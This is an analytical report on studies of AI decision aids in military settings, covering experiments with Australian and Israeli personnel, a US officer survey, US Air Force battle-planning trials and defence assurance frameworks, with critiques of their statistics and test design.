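In August and September 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra tested 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the experiment in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They argue that optimists and pessimists about military AI share an untested assumption that soldiers will pay attention to its output.

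Each trainee played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Some civilians in the area carried weapons, so the gunner could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The trainees watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, in which someone appeared near the team, and clicked a mouse if they decided to shoot.

The researchers filmed two series of clips. In the first, a person in military or civilian clothing came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the second, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The right decision was to shoot anyone who produced a weapon and to hold fire otherwise. Some clips had text labels imitating those of Athena AI, a commercial program that recognises objects in video. Some of the labels were wrong.

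The first 54 trainees saw clear footage, and the labels had no effect on their decisions. The researchers suspected that the weapons had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27 trainees (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*).

The table gives the main results of their statistical models. A negative number means a right decision was less likely than average, and the standard error in brackets shows how uncertain the estimate is. As a rule of thumb, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least twice the size of its standard error.

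| | First series, clear | First series, blurred | Second series, clear | Second series, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or phone, not a weapon | −1.72 (0.18) | −1.67 (0.22) | −0.29 (0.25) | −1.06 (0.39) |
| Correct label | 0.00 (0.21) | 0.14 (0.30) | 0.44 (0.39) | −0.27 (0.40) |
| No label | 0.14 (0.21) | −0.55 (0.31) | −0.15 (0.34) | 0.29 (0.43) |

In the first series, decisions depended heavily on what the person carried. For someone in military clothing with a wrong label, the estimated chance of a right decision was 94 per cent if the person held a rifle and 32 per cent if they held a camera. In the blurred clips, the figures were 87 and 20 per cent. The trainees therefore shot most of these people with cameras, which Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute to the camera's unusual shape. None of the estimates for labels was statistically significant.

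Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also conclude that the trainees hesitated to fire, but their figures suggest that the main fault was shooting too readily. They report that in the clear clips trainees were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9 per cent when they should have shot. If half the clips called for each decision, those rates would give an overall score of 82.5 per cent, but the actual score was 77.6. The figures fit much better if 96.1 per cent of the trainees' decisions to hold fire were right, along with 68.9 per cent of their decisions to shoot. On that reading, they shot about 97 per cent of the armed people and 41 per cent of the unarmed ones in the clear clips, and about 92 and 52 per cent respectively in the blurred clips.

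Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees ignored the labels because they trusted their own eyes. The trainees were confident even when they were wrong. They were also more confident about the blurred clips than the clear ones, although their overall score fell to 69.4 per cent. But they often misjudged what they saw on camera, and a correct label could have saved many of the people they shot.

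### Why the labels may matter elsewhere

The absence of a significant effect is weak evidence that labels have no effect. Each model uses 324 decisions for the clear clips or 162 for the blurred clips, about a third of them for each type of label. For a person in military clothing holding a camera in the clear clips, the modelled chance of a right decision is 35 per cent on average across the three label conditions. Given the standard error, the chance with a correct label could plausibly be from 26 to 45 per cent. At the upper end, correct labels would save about ten more people in every hundred.

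The largest label estimate, −0.55 for clips with no label in the blurred first series, is close to statistical significance. If the effect is real, it suggests that even a wrong label helped, perhaps by drawing attention to the object, but the estimate could easily be due to chance.

The models also average the effect of labels over armed and unarmed people, rather than estimating it separately. Trainees already shot nearly everyone with a rifle, so a correct label could hardly improve those decisions. Labels could have helped far more when the person held a camera.

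More seriously, the full set of clips contained as many wrong labels as correct ones. In a choice between two answers, a label that is right half the time provides no information, so it is best ignored. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels could be wrong. Many trainees said that they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed. This would have been an overreaction if the labels had been right 95 per cent of the time, but here it was good judgement. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time and shows its confidence level.

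The trainees felt that the labels had some influence on them. After each clip, the researchers asked how the labels had affected the decision. In the blurred clips, trainees reported a good or bad effect about 62 per cent of the time when the label was correct and 67 per cent when it was wrong. They tended to call a label helpful if it agreed with them, whether or not it was right. People are poor at reporting their own reasoning, as the pilots who "remembered" absent cues showed, but these answers do not fit well with the idea that the labels had no influence.

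The task also lacked some of the conditions in which people over-rely on machines. The students in Skitka's study followed wrong instructions while most of their attention was on a joystick. The Australian trainees had nothing else to do, and some complained that 20 seconds was too long and removed any sense of urgency. A 2023 pilot study by the same team suggested that labels did have some influence, and Dobos and colleagues accept that labels may matter in real battles. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues go too far in suggesting that the results make some of the ethical concern about such software unwarranted or premature.

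### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, 2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments with a much larger sample of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants had to decide whether to approve strikes, using intelligence from either human analysts or the researchers' close replica of an AI system used in military targeting.

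In their project description, Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler asked whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because of the AI's limits and doubts about who would answer for its mistakes. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve strikes based on intelligence from human analysts than from the AI. The gap was widest when the strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). Neither his article nor the paper's abstract gives the size of the gap.

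Shereshevsky adds that the study found no evidence of automation bias, which is true if the term means trusting a machine more than a person. But people can trust a machine less than a person and still trust it too much. Suppose that 60 of 100 proposed strikes are justified, and that officers approve 80 of the 100 when the intelligence comes from humans and 70 when it comes from the AI. By the study's measure these officers are averse to the algorithm, yet they approve at least ten unjustified strikes on its advice. To show that the aversion was a mistake, the researchers would also need to know which strikes were justified.

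The wider gap at higher levels of collateral damage can be rational, because an officer should demand more certainty before a strike that could kill many civilians. Suppose the officer believes that human analysts are right 93 per cent of the time and the AI 88 per cent. If a wrongful strike is four times as bad as a missed target, the officer should approve anything with more than an 80 per cent chance of being right, and both sources pass. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 91 per cent, and only the human intelligence passes. A small, constant difference in perceived reliability can therefore produce a large difference in approvals when the stakes are high. Whether that difference is justified depends mainly on whether the officer's beliefs about the two sources are accurate.

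Participants' personal traits also affected their decisions. A reader's notes on the paper, posted under Schneier's summary, list vengefulness towards the adversary, being male and conservative politics as factors that raised approval. None of these bears on whether a target is valid. Human approval is therefore an uneven safeguard even when the person doesn't defer to the machine, because whether a borderline target is approved may depend on who is on duty.

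### Whether explanations improve decisions

Shereshevsky reports that the gap between AI and human intelligence disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The reader's notes describe this information as three points of source data shown with each strike. They also suggest that only the second experiment included it. If so, other differences between the two experiments may have contributed to the result.

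The disappearance of the gap does not show that participants made better decisions. Suppose that 80 of 100 proposed strikes are justified and 20 are not, and that officers approve 80 strikes in total when the intelligence comes from humans. Source data could raise approvals of the AI's proposals to the same number in very different ways:

| | Justified strikes approved | Unjustified strikes approved | Total approved |
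|---|---|---|---|
| AI without source data | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Source data make officers more accepting | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Source data make officers more discerning | 76 | 4 | 80 |

The aversion disappears in both cases, but the more accepting officers approve two more unjustified strikes than before, while the more discerning officers approve ten fewer. The gap could also close because officers who saw the data became more doubtful about the human analysts. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* describes "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations. This is encouraging, but people can think carefully and still be wrong, so the reported results don't show whether the source data helped officers tell justified strikes from unjustified ones.

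In a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) reports that experienced professionals did cognitive tasks more accurately with AI agents whose recommendations were relatively explainable. If the agents were usually right, this could be because people accepted more of their advice. People who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. People who did not consider themselves experts were significantly more likely to accept an agent's recommendations about user-interface settings when the presentation changed each time. Changing how advice looks can evidently raise acceptance without improving the advice, so a rise in acceptance is a poor measure of an explanation's value.

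There is still a good argument for showing source data, because it gives an officer something to check, much as the information aid did in the experiment by Rovira and colleagues. A fluent account of the software's reasoning may only persuade. But the officer sees only the data the system has selected. Another commenter on Schneier's post, who describes past work with intelligence analysts, objected that an analyst cannot tell whether an AI system has left something out. Three pieces of evidence that a building is a weapons store are much less convincing if a fourth, which the system does not display, shows that a family has moved in. A test of explanations should therefore include cases in which the displayed data support a strike but other available evidence contradicts it.

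### What American officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many of the country's future generals and admirals. Lushenko asked them to imagine a large war against an equally powerful enemy in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

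The versions varied at random in nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, who regulated it, and the harm to civilians. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each one changed the average rating.

| Change in the technology | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian casualties instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
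| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| Gathering intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect, more than one full step on the five-point scale. Officers' trust fell once casualties exceeded about 20, however much the technology contributed to the mission. This is consistent with the Israeli participants' greater reluctance to rely on AI when civilians were in danger.

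Full autonomy reduced trust even more when the technology carried out strikes. One officer wanted precision above 95 per cent from any strike system "without a human to hold accountable". But the officers also trusted manually operated technology less than technology in which people and software shared control. Whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space made no meaningful difference to their trust, and neither did its adoption by China or Russia.

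The officers were fairly trusting overall. Their trust in fully autonomous technology still averaged 0.59, above the neutral midpoint of 0.5, although several wrote that they would never fully trust it or let it have the final say. At the highest level of civilian casualties, average trust was 0.47.

Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the scenario described a technology used in battle for purposes that included strikes, intelligence gathering and relaying communications. He argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, which is plausible but untested. The scenario also stated how precise the technology was and how many civilians it would harm. An officer reviewing a target may have only rough estimates of both, and the software may have produced them.

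### Surveys and operational pressure

Lushenko thinks his results challenge claims that service members uncritically defer to machines. They show that senior officers have demanding standards when they think about AI in the abstract. But what people say about a machine can differ from how they use it. Skitka's students rated their monitor as less reliable than it was, but still followed about 65 per cent of its wrong instructions.

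An approval in an experiment is closer to a real decision than a rating is, because the participant has to commit to an answer. But the Israeli participants could refuse a strike without letting a real enemy escape or having to explain themselves to a commander. They also knew that researchers would study their answers, which may have made them more cautious. A commenter on Schneier's post suggested this and quoted the paper's mention of reports that many operators in Gaza approved targets in as little as 20 seconds. Those reports do not necessarily contradict the experiments. An officer who doubts a single recommendation in a survey may approve one late in a night shift because the earlier ones caused no trouble.

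The Australian trainees' task was closest to combat in that they had to act on moving images. But a real gunner may watch the same checkpoint for hours before anyone appears, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues list fatigue among the things their short clips left out.

All three studies also leave out guilt. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a system because it lets them share the blame if something goes wrong. This motive would be weak in an experiment where nobody dies, so experiments may understate how much people defer in war. In Lushenko's survey, officers who favoured requiring Congress to approve the military's use of AI also trusted it more, and he suggests that such approval may help shield commanders from blame. However, the result was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and officers could have other reasons to value political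 approval.

Even if aversion persists under pressure, it may not reduce the number of strikes. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that might find 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. If officers approved every target from the human-led process but only one in five from the AI system, they would authorise 100 strikes a year from the former and 3,650 from the latter.

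## The US Air Force trials of machine-made battle plans

The Australian and Israeli experiments gave each participant one label or one proposed strike at a time, whereas planning software can give an officer hundreds of proposals in an hour. Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested such software in Las Vegas, in two-week trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Programmers build tools during each trial. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons from consoles, then use the tools in simulated combat.

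The Air Force divides command into 52 kinds of decision, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Each of the three sprints in 2025 covered one kind, and a larger trial in May 2026, called MASH, combined all three.

| Trial | Task for the software | Programmers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List the actions that are possible, allowed and desirable against an object | Four companies and a military team | American and Canadian battle managers |
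| DASH 2, July 2025 | Rank the weapons available to destroy a target | Six companies and a military team | American battle managers |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a full plan, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces | Six companies and a military team | American, British and Canadian operators |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Six companies and a military team | US Air Force and Space Force personnel |

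The Air Force calls the resulting plans courses of action. In one, a bomber might fly a particular route, with a tanker to refuel it and other aircraft to jam the enemy's radars.

### How the trials compared crews

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the Air Force's account of the first trial. Battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new software. With the software, their average decision time fell to one-seventh of what it had been. The tools responded to more than twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions as the crews had alone. The officer in charge described the machines' errors as "on par with human error".

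Because the crews worked without the software first, practice may account for some of the gain. Practice is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but it could hide a small loss of accuracy. Testers can remove this problem by having half the crews start with the software and half without it.

In the second trial, battle managers sat beside the programmers during 45-minute practice runs and told them what to fix. This is a good way to develop software, but it makes the final test harder to interpret, because a tool corrected on one set of scenarios will probably do better on similar scenarios than on unfamiliar ones. The Air Force has not said how much the final scenarios differed from the practice runs.

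### Ten plans in eight seconds

In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind DASH, told reporters that in the second trial the software took about eight seconds to generate ten courses of action, while the human crew took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense calculated in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the software was about 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. The two ratios cannot describe the same measurement, and the Air Force has not explained the difference.

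Claude's figure of eight seconds also excludes the time a person needs to read the plans. If an officer spends a minute on each of the ten plans, the job takes just over ten minutes, compared with 16 without the software.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. At a minute per solution, an officer would need about five hours to read the roughly 300 solutions to a single problem. The tools ranked their solutions, so an officer would normally look only at the top few. The share of valid plans among the top few matters more than the share among all the solutions, but the Air Force has not published the figure for the top few.

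According to the official release, the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance", but Claude said its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor.

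Both accounts can be true. The release also mentions a tool whose recommendations were about 70 per cent valid, and says a single correction would have raised that above 90. Suppose that people and software both get 70 per cent of their plans right. A crew that writes three plans will produce about one bad plan, while a tool that writes 6,000 will produce about 1,800. The error rate is the same, but someone has to stop far more bad plans from being used.

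The error in Claude's example is also hard to catch, because the aircraft, the range and the target may all be right, and only someone who knows the weapon's sensor and the local weather will see the problem. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the software was useful because it could suggest weapons and sensors he would not have thought of. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The tool may therefore help most with the equipment a crew knows least about, which is also where the crew is least able to spot a mistake.

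### 97 per cent against 48

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that in the third trial, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. People took around 19 minutes to produce a course of action, while the tools took less than a minute.

Ohlund explained some of the gap in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship or investigating a strange radio signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including missile performance tables, and people forgot or misremembered some of the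 material under pressure.

The software received the same documents, but the company behind the best tool had standardized the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its program. The trial therefore compared well-prepared software with people doing unfamiliar work. The comparison is still useful, because officers also face unfamiliar problems in war and software retrieves figures such as missile ranges more reliably than tired officers do. But it is a poor guide to how an experienced staff would perform with data it uses every day, or how the tool would perform with data that nobody had prepared. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

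The trial was also a weak test of whether the tools had overcome the problem Claude described, because the simulation could not fully represent weather and organisers announced effects such as closed airfields by hand. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but a plan with no invented facts can still call for using an infrared weapon in cloud.

### The 2026 trials

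In MASH, the output of one company's tool became the input of another's. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes a captain who said the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task but, a week later, could finish five or six in that time with the software. The Air Force also reported more and better plans in the second week, but gave no accuracy figure. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way.

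Accuracy matters more when tools work in sequence. If each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chain is right about 91 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, the chain is right only 73 per cent of the time. In the Air Force's scheme, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If each of the 13 steps were right 97 per cent of the time, about two plans in three would be free of errors.

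Another DASH trial followed in July 2026, with a crew led by a member of the Space Force. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes software that measured crews' performance as they worked, with and without the companies' tools, and scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed during the run. The Air Force's account, published in September, contains no results for speed or accuracy.

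### Who judges a battle plan

Validating a decision aid means showing that it works well enough under the conditions in which people will use it. Testers can check the aircraft-recognition aids in the cadet experiments against the true identity of each aircraft. They cannot check battle plans this way, because several different plans may work and nobody will fly most of them. The 97 per cent figure is therefore the share of plans that some judge or scoring method accepted.

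The Air Force has not said who or what judged the plans, what made a plan viable, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. That knowledge could change the result. An officer as wary of AI as the Israeli participants were might grade the software's plans too harshly, and one who had spent two weeks helping to improve a tool might grade them too generously.

To prevent this, testers can put every plan into the same format, remove the author's name, mix the human and machine plans together, and have at least two experts grade each one separately. They should also report how often the experts agreed. Some machine plans may still be recognisable, for example because they time every aircraft to the second, so testers can ask the experts afterwards to guess which plans came from a machine. Guesses no better than chance mean that the experts couldn't tell the two kinds of plan apart.

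Judges can also miss errors. If 6 per cent of a tool's plans are bad and the judges notice only half of them, the tool will score 97 per cent. Testers can estimate the share of bad plans that judges miss by mixing in plans with known faults and counting how many the judges reject.

The US Air Force's trial gives readers no way to tell how much evidence lies behind its percentages, though such basic facts take little space to report. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) describes a much smaller test, in which three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots each rated 15 answers, produced by three models from five questions, on a scale from 1 (very inadequate) to 5 (very adequate). Three pilots and five questions are far too few to establish that a tool is safe to use, but readers can see this because the paper reports the numbers.

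### Choosing the best of seven tools

Seven teams took part in the third trial, and the Air Force published a score only for the best tool. The highest of several scores tends to reflect luck as well as the quality of the software. Suppose seven equally good tools each produce 20 independent plans, and each plan has an 80 per cent chance of being valid. There is about an 80 per cent chance that at least one tool will score 90 per cent or more. That tool would probably score closer to 80 per cent in a second test.

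The Air Force has good reason to look for the best tool, since it would want to buy that one, but it needs to choose the tool on one set of scenarios and measure it on another. The 48 per cent seems to describe the human crews as a whole, so a fair comparison would use the average for all seven tools. Otherwise, the best tool should be compared with the best crew.

Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the software's 97 per cent and the humans' 48 per cent. Even if the human score came from only 25 independent plans, 12 of them valid, the true rate would probably be between about 28 and 69 per cent. If the software's score came from 30 plans with one failure, its true rate would probably be above 80 per cent. The advantages Ohlund described and the unknown method of judging are better reasons to doubt the comparison.

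### Why 6,000 plans are not 6,000 tests

Suppose that a tool does not account for cloud and one of its 20 problems is set on a cloudy day. All 300 of its solutions to that problem may rely on infrared weapons and fail because of the cloud. If the other 19 problems have clear skies, the tool could score 95 per cent (5,700 valid plans out of 6,000) and still fail on every cloudy day.

Statisticians allow for this by estimating how closely the results within a problem go together. Let m be the number of solutions per problem, n the total number of solutions, and r the correlation between two solutions to the same problem. If r is 0, the failure of one solution says nothing about the next. If r is 1, they all succeed or fail together. The number of independent tests that would give as much information is:

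**effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)**

For 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, the result depends heavily on r:

| Correlation within a problem (r) | Effective number of tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 |
| 0.1 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 |

The Air Force has not published the data needed to calculate r, but it is probably well above zero because a planning tool applies the same rules and data to every solution it generates for a problem. Testers would therefore learn more about the tool by adding problems with different weather, targets and enemy tactics than by generating more solutions to the old ones.

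Even independent tests without a single failure cannot show that a tool's failure rate is zero. If a tool fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through 300 independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent, and it is lower still for higher values of p. So after 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1 per cent.

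Dividing three by the number of trials approximates the limit when there are no failures. With 3,000 independent trials, the limit would be about one in 1,000. With 20 trials, the shortcut gives 15 per cent, while the exact limit is 14 per cent. If a tool's 300 perfect solutions to one problem all succeed for the same reason, they count as a single trial, which provides almost no evidence of how the tool will handle the next problem.

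The same reasoning applies to the absence of hallucinations in the third trial. Its value as evidence depends on how many outputs the team examined, how many different problems those outputs covered, and how reliably the team would have noticed a hallucination. If observers would notice only half of the hallucinations, finding none in 300 outputs would still be consistent with a true rate of about 2 per cent. All these limits also assume that the test resembles real use, so trials run only in clear weather could not show how a tool handles cloud.

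### Testing the crew that uses the tool

In its invitations to companies for the second and third trials, both reproduced by BidNet Direct, the Air Force said it wanted to measure how many opportunities to make a decision the human-machine team recognised or missed, how quickly and accurately the team decided, and how confident the operator was in the result. But the accuracy figures it later published describe the software's own output. It has not published how often crews using the software chose a valid plan or accepted a bad one.

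The two 2025 figures that it did publish show why this matters. If a tool's plans are valid 97 per cent of the time, 30 in every 1,000 are bad. If crews replace the plans they reject with their own, which are valid 48 per cent of the time, a crew that catches all 30 bad plans gains about 14 valid ones. But if it also rejects 28 of the 970 good plans, it loses about 15 valid plans, which cancels the gain. Even a crew that catches every error would therefore improve on the tool only if it rejected fewer than about one good plan in 35.

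The crew could instead switch within seconds to the software's second choice, which is likely to be valid. This works well if the errors differ from plan to plan. If every plan on the list relies on an infrared weapon, the second choice has the same fault as the first.

A full test would compare three arrangements on matched problems: the crew alone, the software's top-ranked plan with nobody checking it, and the crew with the software. Testers can say that the human check improves the plans only if the third arrangement beats the second. The test also has to include seeded errors, which testers put into the plans deliberately. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews miss no more than one error in ten, testers need at least 29 independent errors, all of them caught. If 3 per cent of plans contained a natural error and crews checked ten plans an hour, they would need almost 100 hours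 to encounter that many without seeding.

Raising the share of bad plans to 10 per cent shortens the test to about 29 hours, but may make crews more watchful. A sensible compromise is to test different crews at different rates, such as 3, 10 and 20 per cent. If crews catch a smaller share of bad plans when there are fewer of them, this suggests they will do worse in service, where bad plans may be rarer still.

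The seeded errors should resemble the tool's known failures. They could include Claude's infrared weapon, a tanker that arrives too late, and a plan based on a friendly unit's position from the day before. The crew must have access to the fact that exposes each error, or the test measures only luck. A separate set of errors, with that fact hidden, would show whether crews ask for more information or approve the plan anyway.

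Testers also have to deliberately include cases in which the software misses something. Captain Steven Mohan, another battle manager in the second trial, said that the tools sometimes failed to recognise a particular message. A test could include an urgent message that the software ignores and record whether anyone in the crew acts on it. The Air Force's question about missed opportunities would cover such cases, but only if someone has a complete list of the messages that called for action.

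Workload has to be realistic too, because an officer with one plan to check will probably do better than one with twenty. The Air Force therefore kept participants in the third trial under time pressure and gave them multiple kinds of problem. In MASH, however, the operators also served as expert evaluators. Their job was to find the limits of the software's reasoning while its programmers sat behind them, so they would find more faults than operators trying to get through a night shift.

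First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third trial, said her trust in the software grew because it gave her a good starting point, though she described some of its output as "about 80% solutions". Growing trust may be reasonable, since the tools were fast and often right. To find out whether it is calibrated, testers would have to compare operators' confidence in valid plans with their confidence in the seeded bad ones. If the two are the same, the operators cannot tell which plans to reject, however highly they rate the tool.

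## Design and assurance methods in Australia, Europe and Britain

By the time a tool reaches a trial such as DASH, its developers have chosen what it does, what it shows the operator and which data it learns from. Defence organisations in Australia, Europe and Britain have published methods for examining these choices earlier, when mistakes are easier to fix.

To illustrate the methods, suppose an army wants software that labels vehicles in live video from a small drone. A reconnaissance crew flies the drone and reports what it sees to headquarters, which may later use the reports to choose targets. The software is a decision aid because the crew decides what to report. But if the crew passes on a wrong label, headquarters could still attack a family's van.

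### The Australian method

In July and August 2019, 104 people from 45 organisations met in Canberra for a workshop on ethical military AI. Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020) turned the results into a set of tools in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*. Two of the four authors worked with the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre, which helped run the workshop.

Participants posted 84 ethical claims on an online platform, added evidence for or against them, and voted. The authors kept claims that had strong evidence, at least 12 contributors and more than 80 per cent agreement, then consulted defence officials. The evidence ranged from peer-reviewed papers to Wikipedia articles. The method therefore reflects what informed people agreed on, and nobody had tested whether it makes systems safer. The paper states that the method is the outcome of a single workshop and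 not an official position.

The method starts with five questions, which the vehicle project could apply like this:

| Question | What the vehicle project has to settle |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the AI? | Who can approve, change and withdraw the aid |
| How is it controlled? | What the crew can correct, and how headquarters may use the labels |
| How can it be trusted? | How often it errs, on which vehicles, and whether an enemy can fool it |
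| How can it be used lawfully? | Whether a label may contribute to an attack |
| How are its actions recorded? | Which images, labels and decisions the system saves |

Developers then complete a six-part checklist. They describe the military setting, the decisions the AI supports, how it works with its operators and resists misuse, and the ethical framework behind it. They must also employ suitable experts and test the system. Developers could easily describe the decisions too vaguely, for example as "supports reconnaissance", but "helps the crew decide whether to report an armoured vehicle" makes it much clearer that a mistake could lead to artillery fire.

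The next item is a risk matrix, a table with a row for each activity that records the ethical issue, the risk, the planned action, the deadline, the person responsible and the progress so far. The matrix is flawed because developers estimate the risk "to the project objectives" if they ignore the issue. In the sample entry, the benefit of removing bias is less risk to the project, for instance because stakeholders support it more. But if the vehicle aid labels a school bus as a troop carrier, the children are in danger, so the vehicle project should add a column for who could be harmed.

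For projects above a certain level of ethical risk, the contractor would also have to write a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan. The plan would describe how the contractor intends to answer the five questions, when it will test the system with its operators, and how it will supervise subcontractors. The published version is a draft and does not set the risk level.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" at every stage from research to disposal, though it does not adopt the workshop's checklist. Before handing over a system, each officer must document and accept its risks, limits and controls, and explain them to the next officer. The officer who buys the vehicle aid would therefore have to do more than pass it to an army unit with a user manual.

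The Australian Department of Defence also makes this officer responsible for choosing how people control the system and making sure users get suitable training. If AI is part of a weapon, staff must ask early whether it needs a legal review. A labelling aid may not count as a weapon, but the question would arise again if someone later connected it to a gun.

### The European drone scenario

A worked scenario can expose questions that a checklist misses. The human-factors annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) includes one about an operator who flies explosive drones into armoured personnel carriers. Jamming often cuts the video link as a drone nears its target, so she also has a drone that can finish the attack by itself. She is using it in the field for only the third time.

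The drone cannot tell friend from foe, because both sides use similar vehicles and it has little processing power. The operator therefore keeps its autonomous mode off while it flies over her own troops. As the enemy carriers approach through dust, another operator loses contact with a manually steered drone. The first operator switches on her drone's autonomous mode, confirms the target and loses the video several hundred metres short of it. Her teammate, watching through another aircraft, reports that the carrier has stopped.

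The operator is in the loop only until the signal fails, after which nobody can abort the attack. The European Defence Agency therefore recommends a "human-before-the-loop" approach, in which commanders set rules and priorities for a lost connection in advance. Her approval then has to cover everything the drone might do later. She would need to know the drone's chance of hitting a fast vehicle in dust, which her screen did not show, and whether it would search for the same vehicle or pick another if it lost its target. The drone's hit on the vehicle does not show that she made a good decision, since it might fail four times out of five in similar conditions.

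The annex lists possible benefits and harms at each level, from the operator's task to international regulation. Some depend on the drone's signal. Live feedback from the drone reduces the operator's workload, but losing that feedback increases her workload and stress, so a trial with good reception would show only the benefit. Another supposed benefit, that the drone could attack equipment and hold off when it detects people, hardly fits a scenario in which the targets are carrying infantry.

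The scenario is useful for the design choices it suggests: the vehicle aid should not label anything "enemy", it should make a weak video link obvious, and crews should practise losing the link. Because the scenario is invented, it provides no evidence about how often such drones fail.

### Responsibility, evidence and approval in Britain

Britain has turned many of these ideas into instructions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended ones. Each main organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. It must also send an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants.

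These officers make sure that procedures and lines of responsibility exist. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), they do not test or certify systems, and project leaders manage most risks locally. The level of risk determines who has to approve a project:

| Ethical risk | Approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | Second Permanent Under-Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
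| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which can delegate the decision |

The rating is for residual risk, the risk that remains if all the controls work as intended. It can therefore be too low when the main control is a person. Suppose the vehicle aid wrongly labels 20 civilian vehicles as armoured, and the project assumes that crews will catch nine in ten of these errors. Only two wrong reports would reach headquarters. If crews actually catch four in ten, 12 would. The project could then receive a lower risk rating than it should, and approval from a less senior official, because of a check that misses most errors. Testers should measure how many errors crews catch before anyone uses the figure in a rating.

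JSP 936 also requires a hazard analysis and an analysis of which functions belong to people and which to the AI. Developers must use separate data for training the system, testing it during development and verifying it independently. They must show that it works throughout its "operational design domain", the conditions they designed it for, and that it behaves safely outside them. After an update, they must test its old behaviour as well as the new.

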